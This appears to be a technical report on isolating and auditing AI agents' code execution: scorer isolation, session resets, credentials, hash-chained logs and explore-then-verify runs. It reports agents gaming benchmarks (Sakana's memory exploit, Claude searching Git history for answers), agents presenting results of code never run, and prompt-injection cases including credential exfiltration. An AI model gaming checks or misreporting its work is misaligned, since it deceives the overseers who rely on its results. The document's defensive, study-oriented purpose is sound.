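Unlike an altered function, which runs whenever code calls it, a malicious stored instruction works only if the model follows it, and models usually don't. In a test of hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt over 100 attempts. A stored instruction can't adapt this way, but the model may follow it any time the agent loads it, which could matter for an agent that starts every hour.

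Instructions can also persist in places people don't usually think of as an agent's memory. After the security exercise in which Claude Code sent an employee's cloud credentials to an outside address, Anthropic staff shared the harmful prompt on the company's Slack. Someone then pointed out that some of the company's internal agents read Slack, so Anthropic added distinctive text to the discussion to detect any agent that picked up the prompt.

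### When tested code shares state with its scorer

Leftover state can also corrupt an agent's test results. A benchmark often runs a reference solution, runs the agent's code and compares the two outputs. If all three steps happen in one process, the agent's code may be able to read the reference answer or change the function that makes the comparison. Either can make the score invalid, even if the sandbox fully protects the host.

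Leftover data in memory has caused false passes in KernelBench, a benchmark that asks models to write fast programs for graphics chips. These programs are called GPU kernels and are unrelated to notebook or operating-system kernels. Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* describes programs that passed without calculating anything. The scorer read their output from memory that still held the reference solution's answer, so it marked them correct. Such a program also gets an excellent score for speed because it does no work.

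#### The AI CUDA Engineer

The best-known case involves an agent system that the Japanese company Sakana AI announced in February 2025. The system rewrote operations from PyTorch, a machine-learning library, as GPU programs. Sakana AI claimed that these programs often ran 10 to 100 times as fast as the originals. It released about 30,600 of them, 17,481 of which had passed its correctness tests.

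An outside user then tested some of the programs and found that the system had cheated. Sakana AI's paper, *The AI CUDA Engineer*, now attributes this to "a memory exploit in the evaluation code" that let the system avoid the correctness check in a small percentage of cases. Halfacree (2025), in *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, quotes a public statement in which the company apologised and said the system could also exploit other weaknesses in the benchmark's tasks. Halfacree also reports that Sakana AI had already discarded some early results because the system had reused answers from an earlier PyTorch run. The company's description of the memory exploit is too general to tell whether it also relied on reusing earlier answers.

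Sakana AI made its tests stricter and published a revised study that September. In *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025) ran a newer version of the system on 200 KernelBench tasks. The average speedup was 3.13 times, or 1.49 times when they excluded tasks with known loopholes. Shared memory accounts for only some of these loopholes. In some tasks, for example, the correct output barely changed with the input, so a program could pass without doing the full calculation.

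Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark that tests each program with several inputs and starting conditions. On it, the largest speedup for a neural network's forward-pass operations was about 2.5 times. Varying the inputs makes a leftover answer less likely to match, but it doesn't stop the tested code from changing the scorer.

KernelBench has changed too. Some of its neural networks used to keep internal state between calls, so one test could affect the next. They now receive that state as an input and return it as an output. The lab also recommends comparing each result with the fastest time the hardware could achieve. For example, multiplying two 4096 × 4096 matrices on an Nvidia H100 chip gives this limit:

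```
Operations needed:         2 × 4096³ ≈ 137 billion
Maximum speed:             990 trillion operations per second
Shortest possible time:    137 billion / 990 trillion ≈ 0.138 milliseconds
```

A reported time of 0.05 milliseconds must therefore be wrong. A time of 0.2 milliseconds is possible, but the program could still have cheated. The lab warns that models keep finding new loopholes after it fixes the old ones, and advises people to inspect any program with a high score.

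Later researchers check the labels in Sakana AI's collection before relying on them. *Improving Efficiency of GPU Kernel Optimization Agents using a Domain-Specific Language* (2026) compares its own results with the collection on 59 problems. For each problem, it reviews the programs marked correct, starting with the fastest, until it finds one that neither exploits the test nor only calls PyTorch.

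#### Scoring in a separate process

A safer scorer runs after the tested code has finished, in a new process with its own memory. It loads its functions and the reference answers from files the tested code could never read or change, and it accepts the tested code's output only as plain data. Answers and altered functions left in the tested code's process then can't reach the scorer.

Separate processes don't help if the agent can read the answers somewhere else. Anthropic has seen Claude search a project's Git history, the record of its earlier versions, for the answers to a coding test. A correct output also doesn't show whether the program that produced it uses a general method or works only on the test's inputs.

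Speed tests are harder to isolate from the code they measure, because the timer has to run alongside it. Some programs tested on KernelBench did their work where the timer wasn't measuring. Timing the whole process from outside avoids this, but the result includes start-up time, which can hide differences between short programs. Running each test in a new process also takes longer and requires copying large outputs.

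### Starting a new session when trust changes

The most general defence is to reset at each change of trust. This means starting a new session before handling secrets if untrusted code has already run, and before running untrusted code if the current session holds secrets. For example, an agent that updates a company's prices from a supplier's website could work like this:

```
Session A:   read the website; save the prices as plain data; end
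Session B:   load the prices; get the database password; update the records
```

Code from the website never runs in the session that holds the password. The prices must be passed to that session in a format such as JSON, because loading a pickled object there could run code from the website's session.

A reset has to cover everything the untrusted code could have changed, including packages and mounted files. If the harness sends the model the full text of session A during session B, the transcript also carries over any instructions hidden on the website. Session B should receive only the prices and a description of the task written by someone trusted. The prices may still be false, and a reset can't detect that.

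The main drawback is lost work. Mao and colleagues saw agents repeat calls when they answered follow-up questions in a fresh sandbox. An agent that switches often between websites and private data could spend much of its time reloading. The temporary filesystems on claude.ai limit security damage but also leave Claude without a lasting workspace there.

A checkpoint can avoid some of this work. The harness can save the trusted state, run the untrusted step in a fork, and keep only the plain-data result before returning to the checkpoint. But the fork inherits any secrets in the saved memory, so the harness has to make the checkpoint before loading secrets. A checkpoint made after the untrusted step would restore the contamination too.

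Resets also add start-up time. Podala Narasimha recommends keeping a pool of started but unused sandboxes so that new sessions can begin quickly. These sandboxes use memory while idle, and the paper doesn't measure how much time the pool saves or how much memory it uses.

### Protecting inputs and limiting credentials

Read-only inputs let an agent use a file without changing the original. Making installed packages and settings read-only also stops one step from changing the copies on disk that the next step will use. But code can still change the copy of the data in memory, so a later calculation in the same interpreter may use the wrong values. Read-only access doesn't stop code from reading private data or protect the model from instructions inside a file. The agent needs a separate folder for its output, and it can't install a missing package unless the developer provides a writable location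 for it.

Short-lived credentials limit how long a leftover secret is useful. Claude Cowork, for example, keeps the user's main credentials outside its virtual machine and gives each session a token with fewer permissions. Anthropic can cancel that token without affecting the user's access. A background process could still misuse the token while it is valid, and cancelling it doesn't recover data that code has already copied.

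A shorter token lifetime reduces the risk but can interrupt long jobs. If a token lasts ten minutes and an analysis takes an hour, something has to renew the token. When code inside the sandbox can request a new one, leftover code may be able to do the same. The harness should renew the token from outside the sandbox, and only while the task that needs it is running.

### Checking files that leave the sandbox

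The last chance to catch a harmful file is before a program outside the sandbox uses it. If an agent is asked to make a chart and a table, the harness can accept only an image and a CSV file of the expected size, and discard everything else. This removes altered packages and settings, but also any useful scripts the agent wrote. The table can still contain false numbers, or text that misleads the next model that reads it.

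A coding agent has to return code, so allowing only harmless file types won't work. Cohen and colleagues recommend asking for approval when an agent creates or changes a file that can make a program outside the sandbox run something. They also suggest running such programs under the same limits as the agent. A check based on file names could miss settings in an unexpected place, and people stop reading approval requests when they are frequent. Limiting the programs depends less on spotting every dangerous file, but some development tools need wider access to work properly.

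Notes for future sessions need a similar check. The harness could save the source of each note and require the user's approval before turning text from a website or document into a standing instruction. In the supplier example, the user would see that the new invoice address came from the supplier's document. But a user who doesn't know the correct address may approve a false one that looks reasonable. The harness could instead refuse to save anything from outside sources, but the agent would then have to reread the same documents in every session.

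## Records for auditing an agent's computation

Checks for harmful content do not show whether code produced the numbers in a table. If an agent reports that 12% of a shop's deliveries were late, an auditor would ask whether the agent ran any code to get that figure, which code it ran, and which data and variables the code used.

Auditors often can't answer these questions from the agent's final files. *Knowledge as Code* (2026) counted 1.36 million lines of code that one developer's agents wrote in eight months. About 26% of the lines belonged to programs that the agents ran once and never saved. The survey *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) found that 83% of research systems release their code, but only 38% release random seeds and a trace of what ran.

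### Numbers without a matching run

In 2025, agents sometimes reported the results of code they had never run. In *VIDEE*, Lee, Ji and colleagues (2025) asked Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, to analyse 2,000 news articles. Six of the ten sessions required several linked steps of analysis, and in three of those six the agent wrote code, didn't run it and presented findings anyway. One report included invented counts of 156 mentions of Anthony Fauci and 132 of Kamala Harris. This was a small test of an old model, so it doesn't show how often current agents do this.

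In another session the code ran, but the agent had joined all the articles and cut the text off at a million characters, so its counts covered only 500 to 700 articles.

Newer agents more often mislabel real numbers. Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond fabrication*, studied a benchmark in which nine agents wrote 135 research papers, only 21 of which passed an AI judge's integrity check. They checked 211 reported results from 18 of the papers against the agents' files and found no proper support for 53. Of these, 47 were in the files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, and 6 were missing. One paper gave 1.57 as the overhead of a quantum operation, but the 1.57 in the files was a time in seconds.

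Searching the files for a reported number therefore isn't enough. In the two test samples, a simple search accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported results. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that compares the words around a number with the labels in the files and tests whether slightly different numbers would match equally well. Of the 85 results it certified, 78 were correct. But it could certify only about a quarter of all results, and most of the rest were also genuine. An auditor would have less to reconstruct if the harness linked each result to its run at execution time.

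### What each kind of record can answer

An auditor might have the transcript, a system-call log, a data-lineage record or a checkpoint. A system-call log lists the requests that programs made to the operating system, such as requests to open files. A data-lineage record links each result to the inputs and steps that produced it. It often uses hashes, which are short codes computed from a file's contents that change if the file changes.

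| Question | Transcript | System-call log | Data-lineage record | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Did the code run? | Yes, if the harness recorded the output | Only that a program ran | Yes, for the steps it covers | No |
| Which code produced the number? | Usually, if the code printed it | No | Yes, for the steps it covers | No |
| Which data did the code use? | File names, if they appear in the code | File names, but usually not contents | Yes, if it includes hashes | Only files as they were at the save |
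| Which variables did it start from? | Only what earlier steps printed | No | Only the variables it tracks | Yes, if saved just before the step |
| Did anything else run? | No | Yes | Rarely | Only programs still running |

For the doubled discount, the transcript is the most useful of the four because it contains the failed step. A checkpoint would contain the prices 81, 162 and 243 but not the reason for them. A system-call log would not record the discount, since changing a number in a list doesn't require a system call.

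The transcript is less useful for events outside the agent's own steps. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) describes an attack in which an agent schedules a harmful script to run every hour. The transcript contains the request that led to the script but not the script's execution an hour later, which appears in a system-call log that doesn't contain the request.

*AgentSight* (2025) monitors an agent's system calls and its traffic with the model from outside the agent's code. But Bao and colleagues point out that it follows only programs descended from the agent's own process, so it misses a script that the agent writes but the machine's scheduler starts. Their tool, AgentLoupe, labels each request to the model and passes the label on to the processes and files that result. When the scheduler runs the script, the new process gets the label from the script's file.

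AgentLoupe traced this attack to its source, and did the same for an attack in which an instruction planted in a file affected a later session. It added 4.5% to 8% to the running time of three tasks. Bao and colleagues haven't measured how often labels spread to unrelated activity or fail to spread when they should.

Lineage records are better for following an error through a long calculation. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) extends W3C PROV, a web standard for describing the origin of data, to cover prompts, model settings and tool calls. In the paper's example, an agent makes a decision about each layer of a metal 3D print, based partly on its earlier decisions. If one decision is wrong, the record can show which data led to it and which later layers it affected.

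A developer captures this information by marking the functions to track, and the software saves their inputs and outputs. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (2025) combines this method with adapters that monitor databases and file systems without changing the program. Marking functions gives more detail than the adapters do but misses code that nobody marked, which is a problem when an agent writes new code at every step. The harness can avoid this problem by recording each step as a whole.

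### A minimum record for each step

At a minimum, the harness should save the following for every step:

| What to save | Why an auditor needs it |
|---|---|
| The code exactly as it ran, including failed steps | A failed step may have changed the data |
| Complete output and errors | The model may have received a shortened version |
| Hashes of input and output files | A file can change while its name stays the same |
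| Interpreter and package versions | An upgrade can change a result |
| The state of each random-number generator | A seed alone doesn't show how many numbers the code has already drawn |
| Responses from outside services | The same request may get a different answer later |
| Start and end times | The auditor can match the step with other logs |

An auditor can rebuild the variables by replaying the session from step 1, so the harness doesn't have to copy every variable. This works only if the record includes every step and someone has kept the input files, since a hash can identify a file but not recreate it. In a long session, occasional checkpoints save the auditor from replaying everything.

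The state of the random number generator is easy to overlook. The AppWorld recordings didn't show how the original software managed its generator, so Liu and Lu tested two ways of setting the seed. If the recordings had included the generator's state, Liu and Lu could have restored it directly.

*K-Dense BYOK* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes a free research assistant that keeps part of this minimum record. For each action, it logs the tool and its inputs, the time, the model, and hashes of the files involved. If the agent redraws a chart after fixing a bug, the assistant can warn that an earlier note refers to the old version.

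Scripts are harder to log because they open files themselves. The assistant compares the project folder before and after each script, which reveals changed files but not files the script only read. The log also omits package versions, the Python version and random seeds. It shortens inputs longer than 4 KB, which could cut off part of a long program.

The software around a model strongly affects what reaches the auditor. Brueckner and colleagues gave 20 research tasks to their assistant and to Anthropic's Claude Science, both running the same model. Their assistant's results always included a description of the software environment, while Claude Science's never did. The agent wrote these descriptions, so they have less value as evidence than the log, and Claude Science may still keep this information inside the application. Brueckner and colleagues work for the company that makes the assistant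 and sells a related product.

Tools still differ in what they record and how, and the survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) lists a common format as an open problem.

### Detecting changes with a hash chain

Someone could edit a record after the session, perhaps to hide a mistake. A hash chain makes such edits detectable by calculating each hash from the current record and the previous hash:

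```
h_i = H(h_(i-1), record_i)
```

H is a hash function. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, which make it impractical to find a different record with the same hash. Its results are too long to follow by hand, so this example uses a much weaker function:

```
H(h, r) = remainder of (17 × h + r) after division by 997
h_0 = 0
```

In the discount example, each record is just the total of the three prices in memory after a step: 600, 540 and 486. Someone could change the second record to 600 to hide that the failed step had already cut the prices.

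| Step | Original record | Stored hash | Altered record | Recalculated hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 2 | 540 | 770 | 600 | 830 |
| 3 | 486 | 615 | 486 | 638 |

An auditor who recalculates the chain gets 830 at step 2 instead of 770, so something has changed. But a forger who can also edit the hashes could replace them with 830 and 638, making the chain consistent again. To detect this, the auditor needs a copy of the original last hash, 615, from somewhere the forger couldn't reach. Signing the hashes with a key that the forger doesn't have also prevents the substitution.

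A copy of the last hash also lets an auditor detect records deleted from the end of the log. If someone deletes step 3, the hashes for steps 1 and 2 are still correct, and only a person who knows step 3's hash, 615, can tell that a record is gone. A copy made after step 2 wouldn't help, so the harness has to send out new hashes regularly.

Even an outside copy can't reveal a step that was never logged. If the recorder had missed step 2, it would have calculated a last hash of 716 from the other two records, and the chain would have passed every check.

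Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (*Agent Flight Recorder*, 2026) tested a system that also posts hashes to a public blockchain, so that outsiders can check them without trusting the operator's copy. The overhead was small, typically 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event, and posting cost $2.30 per 100,000 events. The full system detected every edit, deletion and reordering in their tests, with no false alarms. They don't promise that every event reaches the recorder, and the system can't guarantee that entries written after an attacker takes over the machine are true.

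### Finding events missing from the log

To find missing events, an auditor has to compare the agent's log with a record that the agent didn't write. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of an invented firm that claims a person approves every external email. For one email, the agent's log contains a confirmation from its own chat window. The mail gateway, which handles all external email, recorded the delivery, but the server that issues permissions has no record of an approval.

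If the server's log is complete, this one email disproves the claim. If part of that log is missing, the auditor can't tell whether someone approved the email. To support the claim, the auditor would have to match every email in the gateway's log with an approval.

An auditor can look for missing steps in the record of a computation by comparing the downloads in the harness's log with those in the network proxy's log. A download that appears only in the proxy's log suggests that the harness's log is missing a step or that a background process made the request. The comparison can't reveal a missing step that used only local data.

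Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. Zhao and colleagues note that Article 12 doesn't specify which records would settle a particular claim.

### Why the recorder belongs outside the sandbox

If the recorder runs inside the sandbox, the code it monitors may be able to stop it, delete its entries or send it false information. Ghosh gives this reason for recording from the host instead.

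An agent may be able to change its log even without a tool for editing it. K-Dense BYOK has no such tool, but its log is in the project folder and the agent's commands run with the user's permissions, so a shell command could change the log unless something else protects it. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes a safer position for the recorder, between the model and its tools. The recorder can then save each call's inputs, output and time, along with whether a policy allowed the call, and sign the record.

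A recorder outside the sandbox still depends on the sandbox for some information. The harness can save the code it sends and the output it receives, but it may have to get package versions and the random number generator's state from the interpreter. Hostile code could falsify those values, or print a number without calculating it. The record should therefore mark which fields came from inside the sandbox. Replaying the code in a fresh environment can test whether it produces the recorded output.

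### Tracekit Box: signed records of what leaves the sandbox

Ghosh's Tracekit Box runs each job in a microVM that can connect only to a program on the host. Before certain actions, that program requests a decision from a signer, which is separate software that holds a signing key and that the agent can't reach.

| Action | What the signer receives |
|---|---|
| Starting a command from the host | The command, its folder, its settings and any input known in advance |
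| Opening an outside connection | The address and port |
| Copying a change into the user's project | The file's path and a hash of its new contents |

The signer also signs a record when the host uses a credential on the agent's behalf or forwards a model request that it can read. If the signer stops responding, Tracekit Box refuses new actions. If it can't save an important record, it stops the microVM and tries to record how many entries it lost.

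When the job ends, the user can export the records and a second file that identifies the trusted keys. Anyone with both files can check the signatures and the hash chain offline, and confirm that the job's first and last records are in the signed log.

In Ghosh's demonstration, this check passed on 102 records, including decisions about 7 commands and 39 connections. The 13 automated checks took 28.5 seconds, including the time to download and start the system. Ghosh hasn't measured how much the signer slows ordinary work.

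A successful check shows that nobody changed the records after the signer signed them, but not that they were true. In all the published examples, the signer ran under the same user account as the host program, so other software on that account could have forged records. The host program can also make mistakes. Ghosh's tests with malformed input found a flaw, since fixed, that could have sent a credential to one site while the record named another.

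Tracekit Box also doesn't record what happens inside the microVM. If a script runs a hundred commands, the signer receives only the command that started the script. If the host starts a persistent Python interpreter and sends it one step after another, the signer makes one decision at the start and later receives only a hash of all the input. The harness therefore has to save its own record of each step.

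### Activity that security software can't see

Many companies run software on employees' computers that looks for suspicious programs and files. When their security teams evaluated Claude Cowork, they asked why this software couldn't inspect what happened inside it. Anthropic explains that Cowork runs in a virtual machine, which appears to the software as a single opaque process. As of May 2026, Anthropic's partial solution was to let administrators retrieve event logs afterwards, which it acknowledges isn't the same as live monitoring.

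Some attacks look normal in a log. If hidden instructions lead an agent to send private files through an approved service, the log contains only a successful, authorised request. Anthropic therefore prefers to inspect what tools return before the model reads it, even though this adds delay and doesn't catch everything.

A company could install monitoring software inside the virtual machine, but hostile code there might disable it. The company could check for this by comparing the software's reports with a record made at the exits. A connection that appears only in the exit record would suggest that the monitor had failed or that something had interfered with it. Ghosh plans to add this kind of comparison to Tracekit Box.

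### Private data in the records

A complete record can be as sensitive as the data the agent worked on. Printed output may include customers' details, code may contain a password, and a response from a login service may contain an access token. The harness should remove credentials before it saves or hashes anything.

Replacing private values with hashes doesn't always hide them. There are only about 36,500 possible birth dates in a century, so anyone could hash them all and look for a match. Mixing a secret value into each hash prevents this. Tracekit Box does so for the observations in its exported file, so an outsider can confirm, without reading a record's contents, that the record exists and hasn't changed.

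An auditor usually needs to read the contents of some logged events. Bindschaedler and colleagues encrypt each event with its own key and put only hashes and basic details in the chain. The operator can then give an auditor the keys to, for example, three events out of a thousand. The other events stay private only if the auditor can't obtain the key for the whole batch, because anyone with that key can derive the individual keys.

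Records that contain private data are harder to publish in full. *Value-level data provenance in an electronic laboratory notebook* (Penkov and Shen, 2026) releases the audit trail of a notebook that people and agents share, with names replaced by pseudonyms. The full database is private because it contains personal account data and unpublished results. Readers can repeat the paper's counts from the released data, but they can't compare the released entries with the originals.

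## Combining persistent sessions with clean verification runs

A persistent session is most useful early in an analysis, when the agent doesn't yet know what the data looks like or which method will work. But anyone who relies on the final number needs to know that it follows from code and data they can see. An agent can meet both needs by exploring in a persistent session and then having the harness run its finished code in a sandbox that contains nothing from that session.

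Scientists who use notebooks face the same conflict. For *How Scientists Use Jupyter Notebooks*, Huang, Ravi and colleagues (2025) watched 20 of them work on their own projects. Of their 21 notebooks, four were for exploration the scientists expected to throw away, nine held findings to guide their next steps, and eight were cleaned-up documents meant to last. Running cells in any order made exploring easier, particularly when the code was slow, but made it harder to get correct and reproducible results. All the participants came from one university and most were graduate students, so other groups may work differently.

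### The explore-then-verify procedure

1. The agent explores in a persistent session inside a sandbox, and the harness records every step.
2. The agent writes a complete script and declares its inputs, including data files, package versions, random seeds and any date the code uses.
3. The harness runs the script in a fresh sandbox that contains only those inputs.
4. The harness compares the result with the one from the session, using a tolerance chosen in advance.

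If the agent forgets to declare something, such as a helper file it wrote along the way, the script usually fails in the fresh sandbox. An error in the session's state shows up as a different result. In the price example, the session reported a total of 486, and the agent's final script looks like this:

```
import json
prices = json.load(open("prices.json"))      # 100, 200, 300
for i in range(3):
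    prices[i] *= 0.9
print(f"Total: {sum(prices):.0f}")           # Total: 540
```

The clean run prints 540, so the session's total must depend on something outside the script, in this case the discount that the failed step had already applied.

When the session and the clean run disagree, either result could be the right one. If the agent removed duplicate rows during the session but left that line out of the script, for example, the session would be right. Comparing intermediate values in order helps find the cause. In the price example, both runs start with the same prices and first differ after the loop, so the extra change must have happened between those two points. The agent shouldn't simply edit the script until it prints 486.

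The harness should do the comparison, because an agent could pass the comparison with a script that contains only `print("Total: 486")`. Keeping the expected answer out of the fresh sandbox doesn't prevent this, since the agent already knows the number from the session. Changing an input reveals the hardcoded answer. If the first price rises from 100 to 200, a script that calculates the total will print 630 instead of 486.

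#### Choosing the tolerance

The tolerance should reflect why two correct runs might differ. For ordinary arithmetic, a tolerance of one part in a billion leaves enough room for rounding. A tolerance of 10% would accept 486 as a match for 540, because the difference of 54 is exactly 10% of 540.

Simulations that draw new random numbers on each run need a wider tolerance. If each run has a standard error of s, the difference between two independent runs has a standard error of s × √2. If nothing is wrong, about 95% of differences will be smaller than 2.8 × s. Anyone who sets the tolerance after seeing both results can always make it wide enough for them to agree.

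Hashes are a quick way to compare files, but some services change files during download. Anthropic adds a signed label with a timestamp to images downloaded from its code execution tool, which changes their size and hash, so two identical charts can have different hashes after download. The harness can avoid this by hashing the charts inside the container or comparing the data they plot.

### When both runs give the same wrong answer

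A clean run repeats any error in the script itself. Suppose the agent builds its script by joining the code from every step and correcting the format code in step 2 so that it runs. The script now contains both loops, so the session and the clean run both give 486. They would also agree if the agent had opened last year's price list or misread which products were on sale.

To catch such errors, the harness needs a test that doesn't repeat the calculation. A 10% cut should leave 90% of the original total:

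```
import math
before = sum(prices)
# the discount code runs here
assert math.isclose(sum(prices), 0.9 * before)
```

With two loops, the total is 81% of the original and the test fails. The test would not reveal that the discount should have been 15%, because whoever wrote the test assumed the same rate that the script uses.

*Plainbook* describes a notebook with several tests of this kind. Users describe in ordinary language what each cell should do and an AI model writes the code, so many of them can't check the code by reading it. They can compare values from different points in the notebook, for example to check that a filter hasn't lost any countries. They can also run a cell's code on a small dataset for which they can work out the correct result themselves.

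In one example from *Plainbook*, a cell meant to count the years in which each country had played international football counted some years twice. A clean run would have repeated the error. An AI model found it when asked to compare the code with its description, and the user could check the corrected version on a small dataset. *Plainbook* recommends using a different model for this comparison, because the model that wrote the code is likely to approve it.

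### Execution rules that limit hidden state

The procedure above finds hidden state only at the end, by which time the agent may have based many decisions on a wrong value. Some notebooks limit hidden state during exploration.

#### Restart and run everything

In Jupyter, a single command restarts the notebook kernel, which clears the interpreter's memory, and then runs every cell from top to bottom. If each of the agent's steps in the price example were a cell, the run would stop at the failed step. If that cell were removed, the notebook would print 540.

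This is weaker than a clean run in a fresh sandbox because files and separate background processes survive. Following the rule is also slow, since a small change to the last cell means running all the others again. People therefore tend to save it for the end, and hidden state can mislead them until then.

#### Reactive notebooks

Reactive notebooks, such as marimo for Python and Pluto.jl for Julia, rerun only the cells that a change affects. According to *Plainbook*, marimo decides which cells to rerun by analysing how variables depend on one another, and it removes a cell's variables when the user deletes the cell. In the tax example, changing the rate makes the notebook recalculate the tax, so the total does not go stale.

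An analysis of which cells assign and read each variable can still miss a change inside an object:

```
Cell 1:   prices = [100, 200, 300]
Cell 2:   for i in range(3):
              prices[i] *= 0.9
          print(f"Total: {sum(prices):d}")    # error: corrected to .0f, then rerun
```

When the user corrects cell 2, the notebook reruns that cell and any cells that depend on it. Cell 1 doesn't depend on cell 2, so it doesn't run again. The loop cuts prices it has already reduced, and the notebook prints 486.

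A reactive notebook that tracks only variables also misses dependencies that pass through files. If one cell writes `sales.csv` and another reads it, no variable connects them, so the notebook won't rerun the second cell when the first one changes. Reactive notebooks reduce stale values but don't replace a clean run.

#### Linear execution in Plainbook

*Plainbook* uses a stricter rule. The first cell starts from an empty state, and each later cell starts from the state that the cells above it produced. Rerunning a cell starts from the same state as before, so the second run can't build on the first.

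Plainbook avoids rerunning the whole notebook by using a checkpointing kernel, which saves the Python variables after each cell. When someone corrects the loop in the price example, Plainbook restores the saved prices of 100, 200 and 300. The corrected cell then gives a total of 540, however many times it failed before.

Plainbook also tracks the last cell with valid code, the last with valid output and the last that has run since the user opened the notebook. If a user changes the description of cell 4 in a ten-cell notebook, it marks the code and output of cells 4 to 10 as out of date. If the user then runs cell 7, Plainbook rebuilds the state after cell 3 if necessary, then generates and runs the code for cells 4 to 7 in order. It asks the model to check the later code because a variable may now mean something different. The paper describes this as slow and too cautious, since most of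 that code is usually still valid. Editing one description can also change code in cells that the user didn't touch.

If a cell's output is still marked as valid, Plainbook responds to a request to run the cell by returning the stored output without running any code, so the result is not an independent check. Stored outputs also remain marked as valid when a saved notebook is opened. A changed data file could therefore go unnoticed until the user presses the button that clears all saved states.

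The checkpoints hold only Python variables, so they don't cover open files or databases. If a cell adds a student to a database and the user runs it twice, the database will contain two new students.

The evaluation consists of the developers' own experience using Plainbook to analyze data for a university committee on which one of them served. People with little coding experience could use it, and in meetings it was often faster than Jupyter with an AI assistant because it needed fewer clicks. The paper doesn't measure how many errors linear execution prevented or compare users' results with results from another notebook. It therefore shows that linear execution is practical for small analyses, but not how much it improves their accuracy.

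A harness could apply the same rule to an agent by restoring the state from before each failed step. This would have prevented the doubled discount, but it would discard useful work. In the example of late deliveries, it would delete the shop's orders and force the agent to repeat the 300 calls. A harness could reduce this loss by asking agents to put slow downloads in a separate step.

### When a full repeat is too costly or unsafe

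Many clean runs cost very little. Anthropic charges 5 cents per container-hour after 1,550 free hours a month, with a five-minute minimum when the request doesn't also use its web tools. A script that finishes within five minutes costs less than half a cent, plus the usual charge for the model's tokens. But some work is too slow to repeat or must not be done twice.

#### Long computations

If a model takes two days to train, the script can start from a saved copy of the trained model. The clean run then tests everything after training, but not the training itself.

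A clean run can repeat a session's error if it starts from a file saved during that session. If the agent had saved the twice-reduced prices, a script that started from that file would print 486 and appear to confirm the session's result. An intermediate file should therefore come from its own script, run in a clean environment. The harness can store the file under a hash of the code, inputs and package versions that produced it, and rerun the script only when one of these changes.

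If a program processes each record separately, the harness can also recompute just a random sample of records and compare it with the saved results. When 1% of the saved results are wrong, a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance of including at least one error. Sampling doesn't work for training a model, where every record can affect the final result.

#### Outside actions

A clean run must not send invoices or make payments again, so the harness can answer the script's requests with the replies it recorded during the session and stop the script if it makes any other request. Google's *Environments in managed agents* describes a setting that blocks all outbound traffic from a sandbox, which gives some protection if the script bypasses the recorded replies.

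Comparing the two lists of requests can reveal a repeated action. If the session sent an invoice twice and the script sends it once, the lists will differ even if the final totals match.

Recorded replies can't show whether the service would respond the same way today, whether the action was right, or whether it had the intended effect. For example, a recorded confirmation from an email service doesn't prove that the customer received the invoice. For database changes, the harness can do a stronger test by running the script on a copy of the database made before the session and comparing the resulting rows with the real ones. However, other people may have changed the real database in the meantime.

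#### Live data

If a session used live data, such as current share prices, the clean run needs a dated copy of that data. For a code repository, the agent should declare the exact version it used.

A match on the saved copy doesn't show that the data was complete or accurate when the agent downloaded it, or that the conclusion still holds. The harness can test whether it still holds by running the same script on current data. If the result matches on the saved copy but not on the current data, the difference comes from the data, not from hidden state in the session.

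### What commercial services keep between calls

A developer using this procedure on a hosted service needs to know how long a session lasts and how to start a completely new one, and the main providers differ on both.

Google Cloud's *Code Execution* describes a sandbox for agents that can run anywhere, while Google's managed agents, still in preview, come with their own environments. AWS's *Execute code and analyze data using Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Code Interpreter* describes Code Interpreter, part of the AgentCore set of tools for running agents, as a "containerized environment".

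The table follows the companies' documentation as of late 2026, with two exceptions. AWS's time limit comes from documentation for the 2025 preview and may have changed. Cloudflare's limit applies to the 0.x releases of its sandbox library.

| Service | Kept between calls | For how long | Stated boundary | How to start clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Code Interpreter | Files and Python objects | Until 20 minutes without use | Virtual machine; software not named | Create a new container explicitly |
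| Anthropic code execution | Files; also variables with newer tool versions and programmatic tool calling | Up to 30 days after creation | Container; isolation mechanism not named | Leave out the container's identifier |
| Google Cloud Code Execution | State in memory | Up to 14 days, adjustable | Container sandbox | Create a new sandbox |
| Google managed agents | Files and packages | 7 days after last use | Virtual machine | Request a new environment |
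| AWS AgentCore Code Interpreter | Files and data | Up to 8 hours | Containerized environment | Start a new session |
| Cloudflare Sandbox | Files, variables, imports and functions | Until 10 idle minutes, by default | Container; no further detail on the code interpreter page | Create a new sandbox |

Most of these descriptions are too general to show how well a service would resist hostile code. Google Cloud's *Sandboxes overview* promises "secure container sandboxing" and refers readers to two open-source projects for the architecture. Anthropic has said that its claude.ai chat service uses gVisor, but this doesn't establish that its code execution tool for developers does too. AWS gives each session its own microVM in AgentCore Runtime, a related service that runs the agents themselves, but that description doesn't cover Code Interpreter.

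#### Accidental reuse

A new request doesn't always get a new sandbox, because OpenAI's automatic mode may reuse an active container from earlier in the model's context. This mode also uploads any files in the model's input to the container, so an undeclared file could end up in a run that should be clean. A developer can avoid both problems by creating a container explicitly and sending a separate request with only the declared inputs.

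In Cloudflare's service, a developer can create several code contexts in one sandbox, each with its own variables. A new context starts without the old variables, but it opens in the same default folder as the others, which may contain files left by earlier code. Google's agent development kit keeps a single sandbox throughout an agent's task, so a clean run requires a separate sandbox.

When an application offers both Anthropic's container and its own code tool, Claude sometimes acts as if the two sandboxes share state. Anthropic recommends telling the model that variables and files don't carry over between them. Without that instruction, Claude might write a final script that opens a file from the other sandbox, and the clean run would fail for a reason unrelated to the analysis.

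#### Running the script unchanged

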